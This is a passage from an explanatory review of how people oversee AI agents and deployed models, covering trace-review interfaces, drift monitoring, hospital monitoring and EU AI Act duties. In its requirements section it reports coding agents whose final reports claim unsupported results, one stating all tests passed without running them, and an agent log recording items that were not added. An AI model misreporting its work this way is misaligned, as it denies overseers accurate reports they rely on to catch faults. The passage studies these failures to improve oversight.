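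The aquarium errors were small steps in a calculation that looked sensible. For six participants, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

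Participants found the full trace repetitive and tiring, so the researchers tried three ways of condensing it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a short explanation of the answer, with key phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, a requirement might be that the calculation covers four visits, and an assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington.

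The second study had 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They used each design to judge two wrong answers and one right one, and the original trace remained available.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
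| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The flowchart seems to have done worst because it drew attention to the agent's general approach. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include a wrong price. With the specification, participants had to compare the result with the request. However, each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from errors that were easier to catch. The specification also took longest to use, and some participants returned to the original trace because they had lost track of how the agent had worked.

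For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted screenshot. Requirements could now be marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark for missing information or a red cross for a contradiction. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

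The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences:

g = correction × (new average − original average) / standard deviation

When participants missed an error, for example, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the original. The difference of 1.18 is about 0.88 of the combined standard deviation of 1.35, or about 0.85 after multiplying by a correction of 0.96. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

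| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds per judgement | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds when the participant found the error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

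Participants who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not find more errors. Based on the averages reported for each type of response, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

Meanwhile, participants' confidence became a worse guide to whether they had caught an error. With the original interface, they were about equally confident whether they had caught it (3.5) or missed it (3.6). With the new one, they were more confident when they had missed it (4.8) than when they had caught it (4.2). The green ticks may have contributed, because they followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even if the trace wrongly described a requirement as met. This resembles automation bias, except that people were accepting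 a machine's report on its own work.

The study is too small to settle the size of these effects. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. Participants could open a browser and redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. An automatic version would make its own mistakes, though current models might also detect problems missing from the agent's trace.

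### Tools for people who debug agents

Two other interfaces from 2026 produced better results on questions about what an agent had done. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect it step by step, to agents that write software. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's run into an interactive diagram.

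| | AgentStepper | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The agent's exchanges with the language model and with its tools, in one-sentence summaries, beside the changed files | A graph of actions, with failures in red, linked to the conversation |
| Control | Pause a run, edit a prompt or a tool request | Return to an earlier step and start a new branch |
| Testers | 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates | 20 people who had used coding agents |
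| Comparison | Raw logs in a code editor | The coding agent's ordinary text log |
| Correct answers | Bugs: 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12. Questions about a run: 67%, compared with 64% | Questions about runs: 95%, compared with 76% |
| Effort | Frustration of 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 | 44 seconds per question, compared with 100 |

One of the bugs in the AgentStepper study shows why the display mattered. The agent tried to change a file and received a message that it had succeeded, but a fault in the surrounding software left the file unchanged. Participants with raw logs mostly saw the success message. AgentStepper also displayed the files after each step, so people could see that nothing had changed. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant improvement on both bugs, but the difference for each bug was three of five people with AgentStepper compared with one of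 six with raw logs.

VibeTrace's 95% is far higher than the 13 of 24 errors caught in the study of Magentic-UI, but the tasks were very different. VibeTrace's testers answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had failed and why, and the answers were in the trace. People judging the aquarium calculation had to know what was missing from the trace, such as a real ticket price. An estimated price would not appear in red either, because the action that produced it ran without an error.

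Both comparisons used recorded runs, so they tested how well people read a trace rather than whether they could correct an agent. Eight experienced users did try the controls in VibeTrace. One asked an agent to build a web application that suggests meals, and disliked the design it chose. He went back to the step before building began, told the agent to ask about the design first, and kept all the earlier planning. VibeTrace then turned his correction into a written instruction, or skill, that the agent applied in a later project.

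This partly revives the approach of TEIRESIAS, because a person's correction becomes a readable rule with a record of its source. The effect on reliability is still uncertain. On 20 programming tasks, each repeated five times, an agent succeeded in 68% of attempts with skills learned from simulated feedback and 65% without them, a difference about as large as the ordinary variation between repeats. A language model may also apply a skill differently in a new situation, whereas MYCIN applied a rule whenever its conditions held.

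Nearly all the people who tested these agent tools were technical. A nurse would probably find a graph of tool calls harder to read than they did, and she would have less time. She might still judge the result better, as she did with the clinic's protocol page, but none of these studies tested that.

### Six requirements for a shared interface

The results suggest what an interface for the clinic should provide, although each requirement rests on small studies.

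The interface should begin with the outcome, in words the expert uses at work. Of the three designs, the specification design, which compared an answer with the request, had the highest detection rate, and the flowchart of the agent's actions had the lowest. A nurse, for example, should therefore see "newly diagnosed, review due within two months, booked in twelve weeks" before any list of searches and tool calls. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to write the requirement, because an interface that checks only whether a booking exists would display a tick even though the appointment is too late.

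Every statement on the screen also needs a link to evidence that the agent did not write. In the pizza task, the agent's log recorded three added items, and a participant believed it although the browser showed only two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions in several thousand real sessions. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Reports inevitably omit some actions, since a typical session had 59 and its report made only four claims. Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. A link to the search would make that claim look supported, so the interface should link a claim about an outcome to the step that verified it, and flag the claim if no such step exists. At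 the clinic, for example, "appointment booked" should link to the calendar.

An interface should turn a complaint into a case that an engineer can rerun. Zeno does this for a group of similar inputs, and VibeTrace's branches do it for a single run by preserving everything up to the chosen step. When the nurse marks a booking as wrong, the interface could save her reason along with everything the engineer needs to rerun the case, look for similar ones and keep them as a test. She wouldn't have to know which technical details matter.

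The agent's assumptions should appear near the top of the screen. Hardly anyone noticed the assumption about residency when it was deep in the trace. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed assumptions separately, participants praised the lists and two used them to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. A note such as "child's ticket: price not found, estimated" gives the user something to check, as would "treated as a stable patient" at the clinic.

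The interface should also record who decided what, and why. Aquarium prices vary from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use the average, the highest price or only weekend prices. Each choice is defensible and makes a different answer correct. Later reviewers could use the record to see which one the team adopted and to spot criteria drift more easily. Cabrera and colleagues also found that teams often lost the history of how earlier models had performed, because they ran evaluations inconsistently and in different tools. None of these studies tested whether recording decisions prevents such problems, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense.

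Teams should judge an interface by how many faults people detect with it, not by how much they like it. The interface with requirements and assumptions made people more confident in the errors they missed. Participants who used AgentStepper to answer questions about a run felt significantly more successful than those with raw logs, but scored only three points higher. Both results would have looked like improvements in a satisfaction survey.

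Before adopting an interface, the clinic could test it by mixing 20 bookings with known faults into 80 correct ones and asking nurses and engineers to review them in pairs, using either the old screen or the new one. It should count the faults they find, the correct bookings they reject and the causes they identify. It should also compare how confident reviewers are in their right and wrong verdicts, since a reviewer who feels unsure may at least ask a colleague.

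### Brevity and detail

People miss errors in long traces because they get tired or skim, and in summaries because the summaries omit them. Most of the tools try to solve this by showing a short summary first, with the full record a click away. AgentStepper, for example, condenses each message to one sentence focused on what has changed since the previous message, and shows the full text on request.

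Layers help only if people know when to look deeper. Users of VibeTrace usually started with the conversation, then inspected only the part of the run that interested them. Yan and colleagues consider this a sensible way to oversee an agent, and for a run of hundreds of steps it may be the only practical one. But participants in the Magentic-UI studies often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Some did not open every screenshot offered as evidence for a claim.

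Choosing what goes in the top layer is therefore a safety decision. The top layer should contain the details that would change the outcome if they were wrong, starting with requirements that nobody has verified. Routine steps that succeeded can stay underneath. For a booking, the top layer might contain only the patient's status, the protocol page, the permitted interval and the calendar entry. The nurse could check these in a few seconds, and they would have been enough to expose the twelve-week error.

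Someone still has to know which details are important. The clinic could have listed the patient's status only if it had already learned that the assistant confuses new patients with stable ones, or if a clinician had foreseen the problem. A language model could draft the list for each booking and might well suggest the status, but it could also leave out an assumption it didn't recognise as one. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check some full traces at random, even when the short version looks fine.

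### Whether one screen can serve every role

People who look at the same screen are less likely to misunderstand each other. Bäuerle and colleagues describe Symphony as a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that different groups can adapt to their own needs while still recognising it as the same thing. Teams using Symphony share components but arrange them differently. One team wanted a detailed version for finding errors in its data and a simpler one for people who would use the data but not clean it.

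Preferences also vary within a single profession. In the second Magentic-UI study, each of the three designs and the original trace was somebody's favourite and somebody else's least favourite. Shih and colleagues found that some experts wanted text and others wanted to see the data. An interface designed to satisfy everyone will probably become crowded, and participants disliked the crowding in CellSync and the final Magentic-UI interface.

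A better arrangement is one shared record with a different view for each role. For the nurse's complaint, the views might look like this.

| | Nurse | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | New patient booked in twelve weeks; the limit is two months | The request, the reply from the booking program and the calendar entry | Seven similar cases in a sample of 100 |
| Why | The assistant used the page for stable patients | The search text and every page it returned | The search and the page titles both need attention |
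| What to do | Correct the booking and confirm which page applies | Change the search and rerun the saved cases | Decide whether staff should book new patients by hand until the repair |
| What to record | Her verdict and reason | The change and the test results | The decision and who made it |

With separate views, the nurse and the engineer could discuss the same booking while looking at different versions of it. Symphony's web pages store the user's filters and selections in the page address, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same examples. The clinic could use similar links for each complaint. The engineer should also be able to switch to the nurse's view, because a change that appears to fix the problem in the search results may still leave the patient with the wrong appointment.

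No study in this section gave a domain expert and a builder a real failure from a deployed system and measured whether a shared interface helped them find the cause. The CellSync study came closest. It paired domain experts with builders, but they were preparing data for a new model. The studies of agents measured detection more carefully, but their participants worked alone and were nearly all technical.

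## Field evidence: monitoring, incident reports and legal duties after release

User studies last a few hours, but a deployed model may run for years. In that time, the patients or customers it is used for can change, and so can the rules for treating them, even if the software stays the same. Organisations need a way to notice such changes, and people with the knowledge and authority to respond.

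### Two forms of drift

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of drift. In feature drift, the inputs change, which alters P(x), the probability of each input x. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, which alters P(y|x), the probability of each answer y given that input.

Suppose the predictive model at the invented clinic chooses a follow-up interval for newly diagnosed patients based only on whether their home blood pressure averages 160 mmHg or more. It perfectly follows a guideline, also invented, that sets four weeks for patients at or above that threshold and eight weeks for the rest. Then either a screening campaign brings in many people with mildly raised blood pressure, or a new guideline sets four weeks for every newly diagnosed patient.

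| | Patients below 160 | Right interval for them | Model's interval for them | Correct overall | Do the inputs look different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 100% | |
| After the screening campaign | 80% | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 100% | Yes |
| After the new guideline | 60% | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 40% | No |

The model's accuracy depends on how common each input is and how often the model is right about it:

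accuracy = sum over all inputs of P(x) × P(y = model's answer | x)

After the campaign this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. After the new guideline it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Automatic monitors usually compare recent inputs with the training data. One common method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With only two groups of patients, that gap is the change in either group's share, so it is 0.2 after the campaign and zero after the new guideline. The model's predictions don't change after the new guideline either, because the same inputs still produce the same outputs. The monitor therefore raises an alarm about the harmless event but not the harmful one. A clinician would know about the problem on reading the guideline, perhaps before it took effect.

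Comparing predictions with the right answers would expose the fault, but those answers often come late or not at all. A web shop may have to wait a month or a year to learn whether a customer has left. If the clinic's receptionists book whatever interval the model predicts, the records will keep matching its predictions even when those are wrong.

Monitoring inputs is still useful because the two forms of drift often occur together. Leest and colleagues give the example of a web shop whose model uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict who will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customer base becomes younger, but the model's predictions remain sound. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers visit different pages and start to leave, and the model fails. Both events set off an alarm, and someone in marketing could probably tell which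 event caused it.

The explanation matters because each event calls for a different response. A team can bring back an earlier model for a pattern that recurs, retrain after a sudden change, or use a simpler model until a brief disturbance passes. One practitioner described a model that adapted to a passing event when it was retrained, then performed worse once the event ended.

### Who watches what

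That practitioner took part in the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held in six organisations. The groups said that each role watches a different part of the system.

| What people watch | Who usually watches it | Groups that tracked it | Typical warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Data engineers | 2 of 7 | Missing rows or values |
| Processed tables that feed the model | Data engineers | 3 of 7 | A table that has stopped updating |
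| Inputs at the moment of prediction | Machine-learning team | 5 of 7 | An empty field |
| Predictions | Machine-learning team | 6 of 7 | A sudden rise in positive predictions |
| Actions based on the predictions | Machine-learning team and the business staff who set the rules | 4 of 7 | An unusual number of interventions |
| Business outcomes | Machine-learning team | 4 of 7 | Lower sales or customer satisfaction |
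| Events in the outside world | Analysts and domain experts | No systematic record | A new trend or a competitor's campaign |

Checking predictions is convenient because faults from every earlier stage can affect them. But a change in predictions doesn't show where the fault began. Only two teams had diagrams of how data moved through their systems, and one used its diagram to find the filter that had removed too many records. Another team discovered only after several months that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data.

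Comparing subgroups can narrow the search for a problem's cause. A national holiday should affect customers in one country, whereas a broken data feed may affect everyone. One team's predictions shifted for all its customer groups, with more false alarms in some and more missed cases in others. The breadth of the problem was an early clue to an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied the team's data.

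Two groups had turned some domain knowledge into automatic checks, such as a rule that a customer's age must fall within a plausible range. One group expected about 5% of predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear warning. Checks like these would not have caught the clinic's outdated guideline, because eight weeks is still a plausible interval. A rule that compared each booking with the guideline would have caught it, but only if somebody had already updated the rule.

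Measuring outcomes is also difficult because acting on a prediction can prevent the event that would have shown whether it was right. To get around this, some teams make predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them. Others cannot, because of regulation or the risk of large losses. For example, a hospital could not reasonably withhold intensive care from pneumonia patients with asthma to find out how dangerous their condition is.

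The participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine-learning engineers, three platform engineers and two business stakeholders, so their account of what analysts and domain experts do is mostly second-hand. The researchers also did not check it against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets.

### Storing experts' knowledge for the engineer on call

The engineer who receives an alarm often did not help build the model and may know little about the business it serves. Expert Monitoring, a 2024 proposal by Leest and colleagues, would store experts' knowledge in advance so that this engineer could use it.

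Engineers first ask experts which events could make the model unreliable, and look through its history for drops in performance. They record each event as a scenario, noting how likely and how serious it is, how quickly it develops, how long it lasts and whether it tends to recur. The record can also include a recommended response.

The expert also estimates how the event would change the model's inputs, and how uncertain that estimate is. When a monitor detects a change in the inputs, the software compares the recent data with every scenario. It calculates

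P(scenario | data) ∝ P(scenario) × P(data | scenario)

where P(scenario) is how likely the expert considered the event beforehand, and P(data | scenario) is how well the scenario predicts the data. The software then compares each scenario with a reference model based on the training data, which represents no change. The resulting ratio, the Bayes factor, measures how much better the scenario explains the data. The engineer sees the ratios beside the scenarios' names, or the software starts the recommended response automatically once a ratio passes a set threshold.

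Suppose new patients at the clinic have an average age of 60, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The latest 36 patients have an average age of 54. A physician had earlier described a possible screening campaign and estimated what the average age of new patients would be under it.

| Physician's estimate of average age | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Bayes factor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
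| 50 | 3 years | 27 | The campaign explains the data much better than no change |
| 46 | 6 years | 13 | The campaign is still the better explanation |
| 46 | 1 year | 0.13 | No change is the better explanation |

The estimate of 46 is eight years too low, but it still identifies the campaign if the physician says she is unsure. If she is overconfident, the software rejects the correct explanation. Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a threshold of 5. Accurate, confident estimates generally identified scenarios best, but inaccurate ones could work if the stated uncertainty was suitably high.

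These simulations are the only test they report. The simulations do not establish whether real experts can describe events in enough detail, whether the software can identify scenarios accurately enough, or whether engineers find the results helpful. None of the 37 practitioners in the later focus groups used this kind of method in production, perhaps because an organisation with dozens of models would need experts to write and update scenarios for each one.

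The method also starts comparing scenarios only after the inputs have changed, so the clinic's new guideline would never trigger it, even with better estimates. For changes like this, it would be simpler and more effective for someone who keeps track of the guidelines to tell the engineers whenever one changes. The engineers would then check which prompts, protocol pages and models depend on it.

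### What hospitals have reported

Hospitals have published little about how they monitor AI in routine care. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after its development. They screened 628 records and included 18 studies. Only a small part of this evidence came from monitoring systems in live use, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries. The rest included simulations, governance studies, tests at other hospitals, and silent trials, in which a model runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its output.

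The studies show why a single performance score is not enough. In one by Chi and colleagues, a model's calibration (the match between predicted and actual risks) deteriorated, although its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. If a model predicts risks of 10% and 20% for two groups whose actual risks have risen to 20% and 40%, it still ranks the groups correctly. Its AUC, which measures ranking, may not change, but a doctor who relies on the predictions will underestimate the risk by half.

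A useful model can also appear to get worse, as Kim and colleagues showed in a study of feedback loops. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond to every warning and prevent 30 of these cases. Only ten patients then deteriorate, so the share of warnings that look correct in the records falls from 40% to 10%. An engineer who retrained the model on these records could teach it that such patients are safe, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. Someone who knows how staff respond to the warnings can prevent this mistake.

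Some hospitals combine performance figures with other evidence. Rohren and colleagues linked false alarms to scanner make and image flaws, and documented a probable case of automation bias. Thomas and colleagues described a service in which consultants read cases a second time and staff tracked patients who came back. The service also investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions.

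El Arab and colleagues conclude that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had a way to correct problems and people responsible for doing so. In a study by Cook and colleagues, for example, staff who monitored technical failures and user feedback also changed the rules for sending images to the model and replaced a model. The conclusion is sensible but rests on descriptions of what different hospitals did. None of the studies was a trial comparing monitoring arrangements, so nobody knows how much a named owner or a review committee reduces harm to patients.

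The review covered only peer-reviewed articles in English, and hospitals may keep much of their monitoring experience in internal reports. A companion paper, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), summarises 25 earlier reviews and finds that recommendations have advanced faster than evidence from routine care. The two papers share several authors and search the same databases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

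### Oversight that loosens with experience

Human oversight can be strict while a system is new and loosen as experience with it grows. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical ones. A physician checks its work on the following schedule.

| Stage | Physician's role | What happens if the AI makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
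| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | The physician can correct it after the fact |
| After the 500th patient | Checks a weekly sample | The physician sees it only if it is in the sample |

Strict review at the start is suited to catching faults that are present from the beginning and common enough to appear early. It also limits harm while nobody knows how well the system works. Even after 500 flawless prescriptions, the true fault rate could still be about 0.6%, by the same calculation as for the clinic's traces, but the short list of treatments limits the harm such a fault could cause.

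Drift is more likely to appear in the last stage, when physicians check the fewest cases. Suppose a change in treatment advice makes 1% of prescriptions wrong, and the physician checks 20 a week. The chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription in a week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over four weeks it rises to about 55%. A single case may also look like a one-off, so recognising a pattern could take much longer. Temporarily returning to full review after any change in the model or the medical guidance would reduce this risk.

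The physician's approval is also an imperfect safeguard in the first stage, because automation bias could lead the physician to accept a wrong choice. Other faults, such as a reasonable-looking treatment that doesn't help, may not be visible in a prescription, and finding them requires information about what happened to the patient.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Many of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

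The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the duties in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards that help providers comply were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

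Under the same amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the duties that will apply to high-risk systems. Providers must design each system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override a decision or stop the system. The system must also record events automatically.

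Providers must examine their assumptions about what the training data measure, as the makers of the health-cost algorithm described earlier needed to do when they used cost to measure illness. They must also review risks throughout the system's life, using data from post-market monitoring, which tracks how the system performs after release.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

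Incident reports cover only faults that somebody has recognised. At the clinic, the software recorded the twelve-week appointment as a success, so a deployer relying on the log would have had nothing to report. A late appointment that harmed nobody would probably not count as a serious incident anyway, so the authorities might never learn about a fault that affected dozens of patients. The deployer's own records of minor complaints are therefore important for finding patterns before anyone gets hurt.

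### Whether experts get the access and authority they need

The Act is stronger on authority than on access. If its duties already applied and the clinic's assistant counted as high-risk, a nurse put in charge of oversight would need the authority to override the twelve-week booking, but that authority alone would not be enough for her to find the cause. Whether the assistant would count as high-risk is uncertain, because classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and a tool that only books appointments might not qualify.

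| Step | What the Act provides | What the nurse and the engineer would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Overseers who can monitor the system and spot anomalies | Time to examine bookings that look normal |
| Reproducing it | Automatic logs, which the deployer keeps for at least six months | The note, the protocol page, the prompt and the software version from that run |
| Finding the cause | Instructions for interpreting outputs and logs | A chance to examine the trace together and rerun the case |
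| Repairing it | Power to override or stop the system, and a duty to report risks to the provider | A say in what the provider changes |
| Checking the repair | Testing before release and continuing review of risks | Test cases and acceptable answers chosen with a clinician |

The Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not specify that they include everything in a trace. A log could show when the assistant made a booking but omit the protocol page it had read. Six months may also be too short for faults that develop slowly, such as the data cascades Sambasivan and colleagues studied.

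The clinic controls access to the logs, so the nurse will see them only if it lets her. The articles on human oversight and deployers' duties also give her no right to rerun a case or to have the provider explain what caused a fault. The Act does require suppliers of models or components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, although many free, open-source components are exempt. The provider's engineers may therefore be able to trace a fault across companies more easily than the clinician who noticed it.

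A clinic that tries to repair the system itself could take on new duties, because a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. Correcting a protocol page would probably not count, but a cautious clinic that is unsure where the limit lies might leave repairs to the vendor.

The Act also lets deployers decide what counts as competence. A hospital could choose an experienced nurse, or a manager who understands the software but can't assess patients. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the time, knowledge or power to act. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match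 separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for medical decisions.

Organisations can fill most of these gaps themselves before 2027. The clinic could name the nurse as overseer, let her pause bookings for new patients, and give her access to the traces behind any booking she questions. Its contract could require the vendor to rerun disputed cases and report the cause within a few days. The clinic could also assign one physician, with a deputy for when she is away, to tell the engineers whenever a guideline changes.
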